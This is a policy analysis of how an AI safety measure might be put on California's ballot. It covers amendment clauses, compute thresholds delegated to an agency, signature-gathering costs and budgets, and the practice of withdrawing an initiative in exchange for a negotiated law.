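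Proposition 24 set a deadline of July 2022 for the agency's regulations, but the automated-decision rules did not receive final state approval until September 2025. Earlier drafts had covered more, including some uses of personal data for advertising and for training AI. Business groups objected, and in April 2025 Newsom warned the agency that its plans could impose large costs and hurt innovation. The board then advanced a narrower version.

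### Proposition 22: seven eighths

Proposition 22 let the legislature amend it only to further its purposes, and only by a seven-eighths vote of each house (70 of 80 Assembly members and 35 of 40 senators). Under its text, no change to the drivers' contractor status could count as furthering those purposes, so the legislature could not change that status at all.

Two further clauses tried to cover future laws. One classed any statute that put unequal regulatory burdens on app-based drivers as an amendment to Proposition 22. The other did the same for any statute that authorized an organization to represent drivers over pay, benefits or working conditions. A law giving drivers collective bargaining would therefore have needed a seven-eighths vote, although the measure did not mention unions.

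In 2023 the California Court of Appeal struck down both clauses. It held that only courts can decide what counts as an amendment under the constitution. It also found that the clause on representation intruded on the legislature's power. Legislators remain free to act in a "related but distinct area" that an initiative neither authorizes nor prohibits, and the rest of Proposition 22 did not regulate bargaining. The court was troubled that voters could not learn of the restriction from the official title and summary, the fiscal analysis or the published arguments.

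The judges left the rest of the amendment provisions in place, including the seven-eighths vote requirement, which they called "virtually insurmountable". They saw no apparent problem with the clause that protected contractor status by defining the measure's purposes. In July 2024 the state supreme court upheld contractor status. Liu, writing for a unanimous court, declined to decide whether Proposition 22 could stop the legislature from later extending workers' compensation to drivers.

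Legislators then used the freedom the 2023 ruling had given them to pass AB 1340, which lets drivers unionize and bargain while remaining contractors. The votes were 60 to 15 and 29 to 10, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1340*, well short of seven eighths in both houses. Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and it covers more than 800,000 drivers, according to the California State Assembly's *Governor Newsom Signs Historic Legislation to Empower Rideshare Drivers* (2025). Uber and Lyft had dropped their opposition as part of a deal that also reduced their insurance costs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill* (2025). The deal left the companies with little reason to argue in court that the law was an amendment.

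An AI measure could copy the part of this design that survived by stating its purposes and specifying which changes would not further them. It could not prevent the legislature from passing separate laws on related subjects, so a frontier safety initiative written by AI companies could not block a later bill on children's chatbots merely by calling that bill an amendment.

### A computing threshold, drafted twice

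Suppose a sponsor wants safety tests for the most powerful AI models and defines those models by training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. The measure covers any model trained with more than a fixed number of operations, which the drafters set at the number used in the largest known training run in mid-2027. Voters approve it in November 2028.

The compute threshold starts to go out of date before the law takes effect. In the table, the largest training runs grow either twofold or fourfold each year, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year. These rates are illustrative, though fourfold growth is close to the pace of much of the past decade.

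| Date | Largest run, as a multiple of the threshold (fourfold growth) | Largest run, as a multiple of the threshold (twofold growth) | Compute needed to match the original largest model, as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2029 | 8 | 3 | 35% |
| Early 2031 | 128 | 11 | 9% |
| Early 2033 | 2,048 | 45 | 2% |

By 2031 the law could cover models that use less than a hundredth of the compute of the largest ones, burdening universities or small companies whose models may pose little danger. It could also miss a system as capable as the one that first worried the drafters, because a developer could by then build one with a tenth of the compute. Raising the compute threshold would fix the first problem but worsen the second, and lowering it would do the reverse.

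If the initiative has no amendment clause, the legislature has to ask voters to approve any fix. Voters would then be choosing between two very large numbers, probably with little idea what either meant.

A second draft could keep the number as a starting point and give an agency the power to change it:

- The agency reviews the definition every year and can change the threshold by regulation. It can also cover models on other grounds, such as their performance in tests of dangerous capabilities.
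- The original number applies until the agency acts, so delay never leaves the law without a definition.
- The agency can raise the threshold only after publishing evidence that the models it would release from the law do not pose the risks the law addresses.
- Any resident can ask a court to order a review that the agency has missed.
- The initiative appropriates a fixed annual sum, adjusted for inflation.
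- The legislature can amend the law by simple majority to further its purposes. A bill that raises the threshold without the agency's evidence does not further them.

Some of this has a precedent in SB 1047, the safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have let a state agency reset the bill's computing threshold from 2027, with the original threshold applying until the agency acted. SB 53 instead requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, and leaves the changes to the legislature.

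The privacy agency's record illustrates several drawbacks of delegation. Its automated-decision rules arrived three years late and covered less than the early drafts. The governor appoints two of its five board members, including the chair. If an AI agency had the same structure, a sponsor who used an initiative to get around the governor would still give the governor a large say in how the agency worked.

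Capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, may be a greater danger in AI than in privacy, because most people who understand the largest models work for the companies that build them or hope to. Money is a related problem because ten million dollars a year would pay for only a small team at the salaries AI companies offer, and the legislature can refuse to add more. The agency's rules also give companies something new to challenge in court. A business group's lawsuit delayed enforcement of the privacy agency's first set of regulations for months, until an appeals court ruled for the agency in 2024.

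### What rigid text protects

These weaknesses are the best argument for putting hard rules in the initiative itself. If the text sets a number, lobbyists can't petition a board to change it or get it narrowed in a draft regulation. A related argument appears in Proposition 24's findings, which describe how legislators considered many bills in 2019 to amend the privacy law before it took effect, including some that would have weakened it significantly. Arizona provides further evidence, since its legislature altered voter-approved laws on medical cannabis and the minimum wage, and courts struck down the changes and restored the originals, according to Ballotpedia.

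Supermajority requirements also protect weak laws, as critics of the children's AI measure argued about its two-thirds clause. OpenAI might have valued the clause for that reason. With a two-thirds threshold, 14 of the 40 state senators can block a change by withholding their votes, and with a seven-eighths threshold, six can. An industry that wants to keep a weak rule therefore needs fewer allies than it would under a simple majority.

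A supermajority requirement makes every amendment harder to pass, while a purpose test enforced by courts blocks only amendments that weaken the law. For a safety measure that will probably need strengthening, a simple majority with a strict purpose test looks better than either a high supermajority or no amendment clause. The main risk is that judges may struggle to tell whether a technical change strengthens or weakens an AI law, as with a bill that raises a computing threshold but adds tests for smaller models.

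The governor can veto amendments even under a generous amendment clause, because they pass as ordinary bills. A sponsor who expects the next governor to be as cautious as Newsom should put the strictest rules in the initiative itself and leave for later amendment only provisions the law can do without for several years.

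## Collecting the signatures and what they cost

Volunteers almost never collect enough signatures within California's 180-day limit, according to the Hoover Institution's *Why does California have ballot initiatives, and how do they work?* Nearly every sponsor therefore hires a petition firm, a company that organizes paid signature gathering.

### The requirement for 2026 and for 2028

A statute needed 546,651 signatures to qualify for the 2026 ballot, which was 5 percent of the roughly 10.9 million votes cast for governor in 2022. A constitutional amendment needed 8 percent, or 874,641.

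Turnout was much higher in November 2026. In the latest count, Xavier Becerra, the winner, had 8,740,865 votes and Steve Hilton had 4,571,086, for a total of 13,311,951. Five percent of that is 665,598 and 8 percent is 1,064,957, so both requirements rise by about 22 percent. The numbers are provisional because the California Secretary of State (2026) has until December 11 to certify the results. They should not change much, since the Los Angeles Times' *Election shocker* (2026) put the total at more than 13.5 million ballots, and 5 percent of 13.5 million is 675,000.

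A petition keeps the signature requirement that was in force when the attorney general issued its title. *Effort to repeal California’s top-two 'jungle' primary system is closer to qualifying* (Gotta, 2026) reported that a campaign to abolish California's top-two primary got clearance in July 2026 to collect signatures for the 2028 ballot, and that its requirement is still only 874,641. By starting before the election, the campaign avoided collecting another 190,000 valid signatures. No AI measure has the same advantage. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Act's circulation period ended in August, so anyone who wants to revive it would have to file again and meet the higher requirement.

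### How a paid drive works

The sponsor and the petition firm agree on a price per signature and a target number of signatures. The firm usually subcontracts the work to regional coordinators, who recruit circulators, the people who ask for signatures in places such as outside supermarkets. The firm and the coordinators each keep part of the price, so the campaign pays more per signature than the circulator receives.

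Circulators generally earn a fee for each signature, and that fee changes during the season. Bloomberg's *In California’s Wealth-Tax Fight, You Can Make $30,000 Collecting Signatures* (2026) reported that circulators were earning up to $15 a signature that April, as more than a dozen campaigns competed for places on the ballot. One circulator, Benjamin Israel, expected to make close to $30,000 in a few months, which would take about 2,000 signatures at the top rate. A circulator typically carries several petitions, and a voter who stops to sign one may sign the rest. Campaigns therefore compete for the circulator's attention as well as the voter's, and a circulator may offer a petition that pays $15 before one that pays $6.

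Only a few firms can run a drive of this size. The Monaco Group and PCI Consultants worked together on four of the five California drives that reached the 2024 ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California ballot initiative petition signature costs*. A sponsor who signs a contract late may find the best crews already working for someone else.

### Invalid signatures and the random sample

Many of the signatures a campaign collects don't count. Some signers have never registered to vote, have moved since they registered, or have already signed the same petition. Others sign a sheet for the wrong county, since California campaigns must submit signatures separately to each of the 58 counties. The validity rate is the share of signatures that count. If it is 75 percent, a campaign needs four signatures for every three that the law requires.

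Counties rarely check every signature. Under California's Elections Code, they first count the raw total. If it reaches the requirement, each county checks a random 3 percent of its signatures, or 500 if that is more, against its registration records. The state then uses the results to estimate how many valid signatures the petition has:

- Below 95 percent of the requirement, the petition fails.
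- Above 110 percent, it qualifies without further checks.
- Between 95 and 110 percent, the counties must check every signature, which can take another 30 working days.

For a 2026 statute, a campaign needed an estimate above 601,316 valid signatures to avoid the full check, although 546,651 were legally enough.

Repeat signers lower the estimate of valid signatures especially sharply under this system. If someone signs twice, the chance that both signatures fall in a 3 percent sample is 0.03 × 0.03, or about one in 1,100. Each pair that officials find in the sample therefore represents about 1,100 pairs in the whole petition. Fifty pairs in the sample would remove roughly 55,000 signatures from the estimate, a tenth of the 2026 requirement for a statute. Payment by the signature gives circulators a reason to overlook repeat signers, so a careful campaign checks the sheets against the voter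 file before it pays for them.

The surplus can also save time by helping a measure qualify by random sample, without a full check. In June 2026 an initiative on auditing state taxes qualified this way two days before the certification deadline, according to KPBS's *Tax audit measure qualifies for November ballot* (2026). A full check would have pushed it to 2028. Ballotpedia's *Over the past two weeks 21 new ballot measures were certified* (2026) explained that another petition that month had a verification deadline of July 6, so it would miss the 2026 ballot unless the counties finished early.

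Well-funded campaigns collect far more signatures than they need. Supporters of a voter identification amendment collected more than 1.3 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voter ID appears headed for California’s November ballot. What you should know* (2026). That is enough to qualify on the sample even if a quarter are invalid. The health care workers' union behind the billionaire tax, a proposed one-time tax on the state's richest residents, submitted nearly 1.6 million, about 1.8 times the requirement, and could have qualified on the sample with almost 40 percent invalid.

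### A worked budget

Ballotpedia compares petition drives by their cost per required signature, which is total spending on the drive divided by the number of signatures the law requires. It doesn't use the number collected because California counties do not routinely release it. The measure therefore depends on the price of each signature, the share of signatures that are valid, and how many extra signatures the drive collects.

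Suppose a campaign needs 546,651 valid signatures, 75 percent of those it collects are valid, and it pays $15 for each one it collects. It must collect 546,651 ÷ 0.75, or about 729,000 signatures, at a cost of $10.9 million. The cost per required signature is $15 ÷ 0.75, or $20. The $10.9 million is the minimum under these assumptions. A petition with exactly enough valid signatures would fall in the range that requires a full check, so the table adds enough signatures to pass on the sample. It also applies the same assumptions to 2028.

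| Petition | Signatures collected | Cost | Cost per required signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 statute, exactly enough | 729,000 | $10.9 million | $20.00 |
| 2026 statute, exactly enough, volunteers gather a third | 729,000 | $7.3 million | $13.33 |
| 2026 statute, enough to pass on the sample | 802,000 | $12.0 million | $22.00 |
| 2028 statute, enough to pass on the sample | 976,000 | $14.6 million | $22.00 |
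| 2028 amendment, enough to pass on the sample | 1,562,000 | $23.4 million | $22.00 |

Fifteen dollars per signature may be too low for 2028. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial billionaire tax will appear on November ballot*, the union spent $31 million gathering signatures for the billionaire tax. That is about $19 for each signature it submitted, and at that price the 2028 statute in the table would cost about $19 million. But 2024 campaigns probably paid less than $15 for each signature they collected. They averaged $15.08 per required signature, which implies about $11 per signature collected if 75 percent were valid.

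Volunteers could save a third of the cost in this example, or about $3.6 million, but they would have to collect 243,000 signatures. At ten signatures an hour, that would take 24,300 hours, or about 24 hours each for a thousand people. The campaign would also have to recruit, train and supervise them, and the table doesn't include that work.

The larger risk is that the volunteers fall short and the campaign finds out late. If they gathered only half of their share and the campaign bought the rest near the deadline at $25 each, those signatures would cost about $3 million and the saving would shrink to $0.6 million. A sponsor who relies on volunteers should therefore start them before the paid circulators and set an early date for buying any missing signatures.

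Volunteer drives succeed where fewer signatures are required. In 2024 volunteers qualified an Idaho initiative that needed 62,895 signatures, and the campaign paid nothing to petition firms, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure signature costs, 2024*. California's requirement for a statute was almost nine times as high. Even the union behind the billionaire tax, which had members and volunteers to call on, spent $31 million. An AI safety campaign would probably have fewer people to help.

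### The rise in cost since 2018

The table below shows what campaigns spent on petitions that reached the ballot. The California figures come from Ballotpedia's page on that state, and the national averages from its *Ballot measures cost per required signatures analysis*.

| Year | Signatures for a new California statute | Average California drive | Average cost per required signature, California | Average cost per required signature, US |
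|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 365,880 | $2.6 million | $6.07 | $6.52 |
| 2020 | 623,212 | $4.4 million | $7.22 | $8.09 |
| 2022 | 623,212 | $11.9 million | $16.18 | $12.97 |
| 2024 | 546,651 | $8.5 million | $15.08 | $14.87 |

The average cost per required signature in California more than doubled between 2020 and 2022 and has stayed high. It fell slightly in 2024, probably only because the 2022 average includes a veto referendum on flavored tobacco that cost $21.98 per required signature. The five initiatives of 2022 averaged $15.02, almost the same as in 2024.

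The rise looks even steeper over a longer period. In 2010 none of the eleven California drives cost more than $5.23 per required signature, while the cheapest drive of 2024 cost $13.59. Campaigns spent $44.7 million to put fifteen measures on the 2016 ballot and $42.3 million to put five on the 2024 ballot.

The Hoover Institution says qualifying a measure for the ballot usually costs several million dollars, but that now looks low for California. The least expensive signature drive there in 2024, for a measure on taxes that fund health care, cost $7.4 million.

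Initiative campaigns nationwide spent a record $193.4 million on signature drives in 2026, up from $172.2 million in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *California campaigns raise a record $798.9 million, the most in state history* (2026). The billionaire tax drive alone cost $31 million, more than the whole increase. That is about $35 for each signature required for a constitutional amendment, more than twice the 2024 California average. Much of the gap comes from the campaign's unusually large surplus of signatures, so the $19 it paid per signature submitted is a better guide to what another sponsor would have to pay. Even that figure reflects a crowded season in which the union had powerful opponents.

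### Why costs rose

General inflation explains only a small part of the increase. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2018 and 2024, while California's cost per required signature rose by about 150 percent. Wages in the state rose faster than prices. California's minimum wage for large employers went from $11 to $16 an hour in those years, and delivery apps offered the same flexible hours as petition work. Firms plausibly had to pay circulators more to keep them, but this can't explain why the cost doubled in two years.

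Competition between signature drives raises prices within a season. By April 11, 2026, six California initiatives on subjects such as taxes, school funding and environmental review had raised a total of $81.1 million, according to Independent Voter News' *Billionaires, Voter ID, Uber and More* (2026). Hospital groups had raised another $38.7 million for their own fights. Campaigns with that much money can outbid one another for the same circulators, and they tend to need circulators at the same time because most aim to submit by mid-April. The Hoover Institution notes that rates rise as deadlines approach.

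Crowding explains less of the long-run trend. The fifteen measures on the 2016 ballot needed about 7.2 million valid signatures in total, and the five on the 2024 ballot needed about 2.8 million, so campaigns in 2024 bought less than half as many signatures at more than twice the cost. These totals leave out petitions that failed or that sponsors withdrew, which also occupied circulators, but it would take a great many of them to close the gap.

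The higher requirement after 2018 may have contributed. Turnout in that year's election for governor raised the number of signatures required for a statute by 70 percent, from 365,880 to 623,212, while the circulation period stayed at 180 days. To collect signatures faster, a campaign needs more circulators, including less productive ones, and must send them to worse locations. If this explanation is right, the 22 percent rise for 2028 will raise the price of each signature as well as the number a campaign has to buy, and the estimates in the budget table are too low. However, the average cost rose only modestly in 2020, the first year most petitions faced the higher requirement, which counts against this explanation.

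Evidence that short circulation periods raise costs is also mixed. Sponsors of a veto referendum have 90 days to collect signatures, and the 2022 tobacco referendum was that year's most expensive drive per required signature. But the 2016 referendum on California's plastic bag ban cost $5.77 per required signature, slightly less than that year's average of $6.20.

State laws can also raise costs. Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure signature costs, 2026* lists limits on who may circulate petitions, bans on payment by the signature, and distribution rules that require signatures from many parts of a state. When a state bans payment by the signature, campaigns have to pay by the hour, so the campaign, not the circulator, bears the cost of a slow day. Distribution rules force campaigns to work in thinly populated areas, where a circulator meets fewer voters.

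Arkansas and Utah banned payment by the signature in 2021, according to Ballotpedia's *Pay per signature*, and Florida also has a ban. In 2024 the average cost per required signature was $23.13 in Florida and $41.34 in Arkansas, both well above the national average. Those averages cover only two petitions in Florida and one in Arkansas, and all three states also changed other rules. In Marketplace's *The cost of getting citizen led initiatives on the ballot has nearly* (2022), Ballotpedia's Ryan Byrne said only that the new rules "could be driving up the cost." Such rules cannot explain the increase in California, where the average more than doubled even though campaigns can pay by the signature and there is no distribution rule.

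A sponsor can't control most of these causes but can choose when to collect. A petition circulated in the spring or summer of 2027 would probably compete with fewer others than one circulated in early 2028, and its signatures would still count for the November 2028 ballot. If the price per signature fell from $15 to $11, the 2028 statute in the budget table would cost about $3.9 million less. The sponsor would have to fix the text up to a year earlier, though, which is a drawback for an AI measure. The savings are more likely to justify this if the measure leaves technical definitions to an agency instead of writing them into the text.

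### Electronic signatures

In *$7 Signatures Block Citizen Access to Ballot Initiative Process* (2020), the California advocacy group Consumer Watchdog treated that year's average cost of $7.22 per signature as prohibitive and argued that electronic signatures would open the process to ordinary citizens. The average has since doubled, which strengthens the argument. Griffiths (2026) likewise observed in *California Is Spending More on Ballot Measures Than the Rest of America* that record signature costs make it harder for grassroots groups to reach voters.

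An online system could check each signer against the voter file immediately and reject repeat signers. In the worked example, 182,000 of the 729,000 signatures are invalid, so a system that eliminated them would save $2.7 million, or a quarter of the cost. Letting supporters sign from a link without meeting a circulator would save more, but it is uncertain how many would do so. Campaigns might end up paying for online advertising instead of circulators, and people may need a conversation about an unfamiliar subject such as frontier AI before they sign.

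California does not accept electronic signatures on statewide initiative petitions, and a state appeals court held in 2011 that the Elections Code did not permit them. Allowing them would take a new law, so sponsors should plan on paper petitions for 2028. Electronic signatures would also help opponents by making it cheaper for an AI company to qualify a countermeasure. But signature costs are a smaller obstacle for a company than for a donor-funded campaign, so the change would probably help the campaign more.

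## Withdrawing a measure in exchange for a law

A sponsor who has paid for enough signatures to put a measure on the ballot can use it to bargain with the legislature. In California, the sponsor can still withdraw the measure at that stage. Sponsors who withdraw usually do so because the legislature has passed a bill that they accept instead. On June 25, 2026, the last day to withdraw measures from that year's ballot, sponsors withdrew five initiatives.

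### The 2014 law

Until 2014, proponents could not withdraw an initiative once they had filed the signatures, even if the legislature had since solved the problem. The California Legislature's *SB 1253* (2014) moved certification to the 131st day before the election and let proponents withdraw at any time before certification. Until that day, a measure with enough valid signatures is eligible but not yet certified. The next certification day for a general election is June 29, 2028.

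Donors and signers have no say in a withdrawal, although each petition must warn signers that the proponents can withdraw the measure. SB 1253 required every proponent to sign the withdrawal notice. That requirement nearly upset a deal on plastic waste in 2022, when one of the initiative's three proponents held back a letter after the legislature had passed the agreed bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Elections' *SB 297* (2023). The bill's author, Senator Ben Allen, then wrote SB 297, which now lets a majority of the proponents withdraw a measure once they have filed the signatures.

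SB 297 also lets proponents file a withdrawal notice that takes effect only if a named bill becomes law before certification. The notice lapses if legislators amend the bill after it is filed. Proponents therefore don't have to give up the measure in exchange for only a promise.

About nine in ten of the 336 state initiatives proposed in the decade before SB 297 had only one or two proponents. A donor who pays for a petition should choose the proponents carefully, because they can withdraw the measure against the donor's wishes or refuse to withdraw it when the donor wants them to.

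A proponent who seeks or accepts money or any other "thing of value" for withdrawing a measure can face up to three years in custody. The Elections Code, as published by FindLaw, allows "good faith bargaining" to win legislative approval of "matters embraced in" the measure, so a bill on the same subject is safe. Accepting a private promise from an AI company, such as a grant for safety research, would be riskier. Law professor Mary-Beth Moylan said the ban has never come before a court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A powerful union, the billionaire tax and an alleged bargaining chip* (2026).

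### Why an eligible measure gives its sponsor power

Once a measure is eligible, it goes to the voters unless its proponent withdraws it. The proponent can carry out the threat of a vote by doing nothing, while opponents must either accept a bill or pay for a campaign they might lose.

Suppose an AI developer expects a safety initiative to cost it $200 million if the measure passes. The developer would spend $60 million fighting it and believes it would still have a 40 percent chance of passing. The developer's expected cost is 0.4 × $200 million + $60 million, or $140 million, so it should prefer any bill that would cost it less. If the chance were only 10 percent, the expected cost would still be $80 million, most of it for the campaign. Even a measure that will probably lose can therefore get opponents to negotiate.

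The sponsor also has reason to settle, since it has paid for the signatures but not yet for the campaign. If it values the measure at $100 million and must spend another $30 million for that 40 percent chance, going to a vote has an expected value of $10 million. A bill that achieved a fifth of what the measure would achieve would be worth $20 million, so the sponsor would prefer it. Many bills would suit both sides in this example, and the terms depend on which side can more easily refuse a deal.

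Legislators and the governor have a reason to make a deal, because they can amend an ordinary law later. But by making one, they risk encouraging others to use ballot measures the same way.

### Two deals on one day in 2018

On June 28, 2018, the deadline that year, Governor Jerry Brown signed two laws that sponsors had won by this method.

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, spent more than $3 million on a privacy initiative and submitted about 629,000 signatures, well above the requirement. The measure would have let Californians find out what personal data companies held about them, stop its sale, and sue over violations without proving harm. The legislature could have amended it only with a 70 percent vote in each house. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000 to the opposing committee. Facebook stopped contributing that spring, after news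 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested its users' data.

Mactaggart offered to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed an acceptable bill. Legislators rewrote an existing bill, AB 375, in about a week. Both houses passed it unanimously, and Brown signed it hours before the deadline, making it the California Consumer Privacy Act. Technology companies disliked the bill but preferred it to the initiative, which allowed broad lawsuits and would have been very hard to amend.

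The act went further than the initiative by letting people ask companies to delete their data, but its enforcement was weaker. People could sue only over certain data breaches, and the attorney general had to enforce the rest. Xavier Becerra, then attorney general, asked legislators to widen the right to sue, but a 2019 bill to do so died in a Senate committee. Although changing the act took only a simple majority, supporters could not recover what Mactaggart had given up. Attempts to weaken the act in 2019 persuaded him to return to the ballot with Proposition 24.

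The other deal protected soda companies from new local soda taxes. Beverage companies had put about $7 million into a constitutional amendment that would have required a two-thirds vote for every local tax increase, including general taxes that then needed only a simple majority. Cities and public employee unions feared losing money for basic services. In exchange for the amendment's withdrawal, the legislature passed AB 1838, which barred new local taxes on groceries, including soft drinks, until 2031 but left existing soda taxes in Berkeley, Albany, Oakland and San Francisco in place.

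The companies probably never needed the amendment to pass, because it threatened something legislators valued much more than soda taxes and the companies wanted only a small concession in return. Moylan told the Los Angeles Times that the withdrawal law was meant to let the legislature do what the measure would do, and not to give sponsors "leverage for obtaining something else." The soda deal came close to using the law that way. The deal has also only partly held. In 2023 a state appeals court struck down the penalty AB 1838 imposed on charter cities (cities with their own constitutions) that passed soda taxes, and in 2024 Santa Cruz voters approved one.

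### Plastics, workplace lawsuits and a referendum

The 2022 plastics initiative became eligible in July 2021, which left nearly a year for negotiation. It would have charged producers up to a cent for each item of single-use plastic packaging or foodware. The legislature instead passed SB 54, which requires packaging of this kind to be recyclable or compostable by 2032, and the proponents withdrew their initiative in response. In March 2025 Newsom rejected the regulations to implement SB 54, citing their cost, and the state agency had to start again. Because the proponents had withdrawn their initiative, they could not use it to object.

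The 2024 deal concerned the Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), a 2004 law that lets employees sue for penalties when an employer breaks labor law. Business groups qualified an initiative to repeal it. In exchange for the initiative's withdrawal, legislators passed two bills that kept the lawsuits but reduced penalties for employers who had taken reasonable steps to comply. The bills also raised workers' share of the penalties from 25 to 35 percent. The sponsor took some risk by withdrawing the initiative before the bills became law. The California Secretary of State's *Proponent Withdraws Initiative to Eliminate Employees’ Ability to File Lawsuits* (2024) is dated June 24, and Newsom signed the bills on July 1.

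California's average costs give a rough estimate of what these two sponsors paid for signatures. Each needed 623,212 signatures. The plastics drive would have cost $4.5 million at the 2020 average of $7.22 per required signature, or $9.4 million at the 2022 initiative average of $15.02. The higher figure is the better guess for the PAGA drive, which took place mostly in 2022. Neither estimate includes lobbying or early campaign spending.

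Companies can make the same trade with a veto referendum. In 2022 the restaurant industry petitioned for a referendum on a law that would have let a state council set fast-food wages of up to $22 an hour. The petition suspended the law until a vote. The industry withdrew the referendum after legislators replaced the law with AB 1228, which set a $20 wage and created a weaker council. An AI company could suspend a safety law this way and then bargain over its replacement.

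### The June 2026 round

The table shows the five initiatives that sponsors withdrew on June 25, 2026.

| Withdrawn measure | Sponsor | What the sponsor received |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on lawyers' fees and medical claims after car crashes | Uber | Limits on some medical claims, for ride-hailing crashes only |
| Liability of ride-hailing companies for sexual misconduct | Consumer Attorneys of California | Stricter background checks on drivers |
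| Cap of $450,000 on health executives' pay | SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West | Withdrawal of the hospitals' measure |
| Member consent for large political spending by health care unions | California Hospital Association | Withdrawal of the pay cap |
| Two-thirds vote for citizen-proposed local special taxes, and repeal of some existing taxes | Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association | A narrower measure on the ballot |

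Uber and the trial lawyers announced their deal one day after both measures became eligible. Each side said it would go ahead with its measure unless a bill passed within a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber, California lawyers say deal reached to avert dueling ballot initiative showdown* (2026). Legislators passed the bill, SB 623, in time. The lawyers' president took it to Newsom to sign and then went with Uber's representatives to withdraw both measures, as Mondaq's *California Enacts Rideshare Safety And Medical Lien Reforms* describes.

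Both sides gave up a lot. Uber's initiative would have covered all car crashes and guaranteed victims at least 75 percent of any award, which would have cut lawyers' fees, but the law does neither. The lawyers dropped their attempt to make companies liable for sexual misconduct, and Consumer Watchdog's *Uber-Consumer Attorney Deal Strikes Fair Balance* (2026) notes that this question stays with the courts. By then Uber had allocated about $78 million to its campaign and the lawyers had raised about $77 million, according to KPBS's *California leaders yet to reach deal* (2026).

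The hospitals and the union did not announce any law as part of their deal. The hospitals' measure would have required the union to get its members' approval before spending $1 million or more on a statewide measure, which would have made its future campaigns harder. Each side then dropped its initiative. An AI company could respond to a safety initiative in the same way, by filing a measure that the safety initiative's sponsors would make concessions to avoid.

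The taxpayers' association accepted a narrower constitutional amendment that left existing taxes alone, including a Los Angeles tax on expensive property sales, according to Commercial Observer's *California Voters Will Decide If Local Taxes Should Be Harder to Approve* (2026). Legislators also removed their own amendment, ACA 13, from the ballot. ACA 13 would have required any initiative that raised a vote threshold to win by that same threshold, so the association's original measure might have needed two thirds of the statewide vote. CalMatters' *Real estate tax-cut proposal pulled from ballot in last-minute deal* (2026) reported that the deal left many Democratic legislators unhappy. The association may not have gained much either, because after the election the Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026) described what the narrower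 measure "would have" done, which implies that it failed.

Campaigns spent nearly $179 million on 2026 measures that they withdrew before the election, by the newspaper's count. That is more than a sixth of the year's total for all measures. Uber and the lawyers probably account for most of it, so it is a poor guide to what a smaller sponsor would have to spend. But it shows that a late deal can cost almost as much as a full campaign.

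### Why the billionaire tax talks failed

The union that withdrew the pay cap kept its billionaire tax on the ballot. Newsom had been trying to negotiate since before the start of the year. Two anonymous sources told the Los Angeles Times that Dave Regan, the union's president, asked for an extra $20 billion for health care in 2027–28, after Newsom would have left office. Regan denied it. In June the union publicly offered to accept a 2 percent tax instead of 5 percent, and Newsom rejected that as "poorly designed."

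According to the same sources, Regan also asked for union contracts at two hospitals and a clinic. He called this claim "categorically false." If the account is accurate, he wanted contracts that no health funding bill could deliver and that private employers, not the governor, would have had to grant. The demand might also have raised a question under the ban on trading a withdrawal for a "thing of value."

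Even without those disputed demands, a deal would have been difficult. Newsom objected to any state wealth tax, so a lower rate did not meet his objection. Billionaires had already qualified two countermeasures and could afford a campaign, so the tax's opponents had less reason to fear a vote. The union's reported total after the election was just over $32 million, nearly all of it spent on signatures. It may have had little left for a campaign, and its opponents could have guessed this. Voters rejected the tax in November.

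### A deal compared with a vote

A deal appeals to an AI safety donor mainly because it saves the cost of the campaign. A statute for the 2028 ballot might cost about $15 million to qualify, and a contested campaign could cost several times that. Legislators can also hold hearings on a bill and fix its mistakes. The League of Women Voters supported SB 297 partly because voters often learn of a measure's flaws only after it has passed.

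Rushed drafting can cancel that advantage. Legislators wrote the privacy act in a week and had to pass corrections within three months. A technical AI bill would be easy to get wrong on the same schedule, so a sponsor should bring a finished draft to the talks.

A more serious drawback is that a law passed as part of a deal lacks an initiative's constitutional protection, so a later legislature can weaken or repeal it by simple majority. Regulators can also delay the law, as they did with SB 54. The sponsor could threaten another initiative, but would have to pay for the signatures again. The governor must also sign the law, so a donor who turned to the ballot to avoid a veto would still have to bargain with the governor, though the governor would now have a stronger reason to sign.

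The public never votes on the outcome, even though more than half a million people may have signed to get a vote. John Matsusaka, who directs the Initiative and Referendum Institute, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *California unions, hospitals strike deal* (2026) that laws should not be "bargaining chips." Critics worry that anyone with about $10 million can buy a negotiation with the state, whatever the public thinks of the proposal. The soda deal supports this concern. The privacy case is harder to criticize because the legislature openly passed a bill on the same subject as the initiative.

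The health care workers' union has tried this method more than anyone. Since 2012 it has spent $120 million sponsoring 48 state and local initiatives, most of which failed or were withdrawn. It also won a $25 minimum wage for health workers, in a deal that included a ten-year moratorium on local wage measures. That might justify the $120 million for a union with more than 120,000 members. An AI safety group would have fewer chances to repeat the tactic, and a first failure might drive away the donors it needed for a second attempt.

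### When a threat is credible

A sponsor's threat to go to the ballot is most credible under these conditions:

- The measure is eligible well before the June deadline. The children's AI measure never qualified, so OpenAI and Common Sense Media had no place on the ballot to trade.
- Polls show that the measure could pass after voters have heard the arguments against it.
- The sponsor has money for the campaign, and opponents know it.
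- The sponsor would accept a vote and doesn't announce, as Common Sense's founder did, that it would prefer a bill.
- Legislators and the governor can deliver what the sponsor wants through a bill. They must finish the text at least three days before the deadline, because California requires bills to be public for 72 hours before the final vote.
- Opponents would lose more from the measure than from the bill, and have no cheap way to neutralize it.

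The last condition can fail even when the sponsor is well organized. In Colorado in 2026, the Restore Our Roads coalition proposed reserving all transportation revenue for roads, and legislators answered with a bill that would have cut the taxes and fees the measure relied on. *Coalition drops Colorado transportation ballot measure after securing deal* (Colorado Politics, 2026) reports that the coalition withdrew in August in exchange for an agreed funding framework, though it was unclear whether the framework would become a bill in 2027. An AI safety sponsor in California could insist on a conditional withdrawal and keep its measure on the ballot until the governor had signed the agreed bill.

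## Whether money wins or only defeats ballot measures

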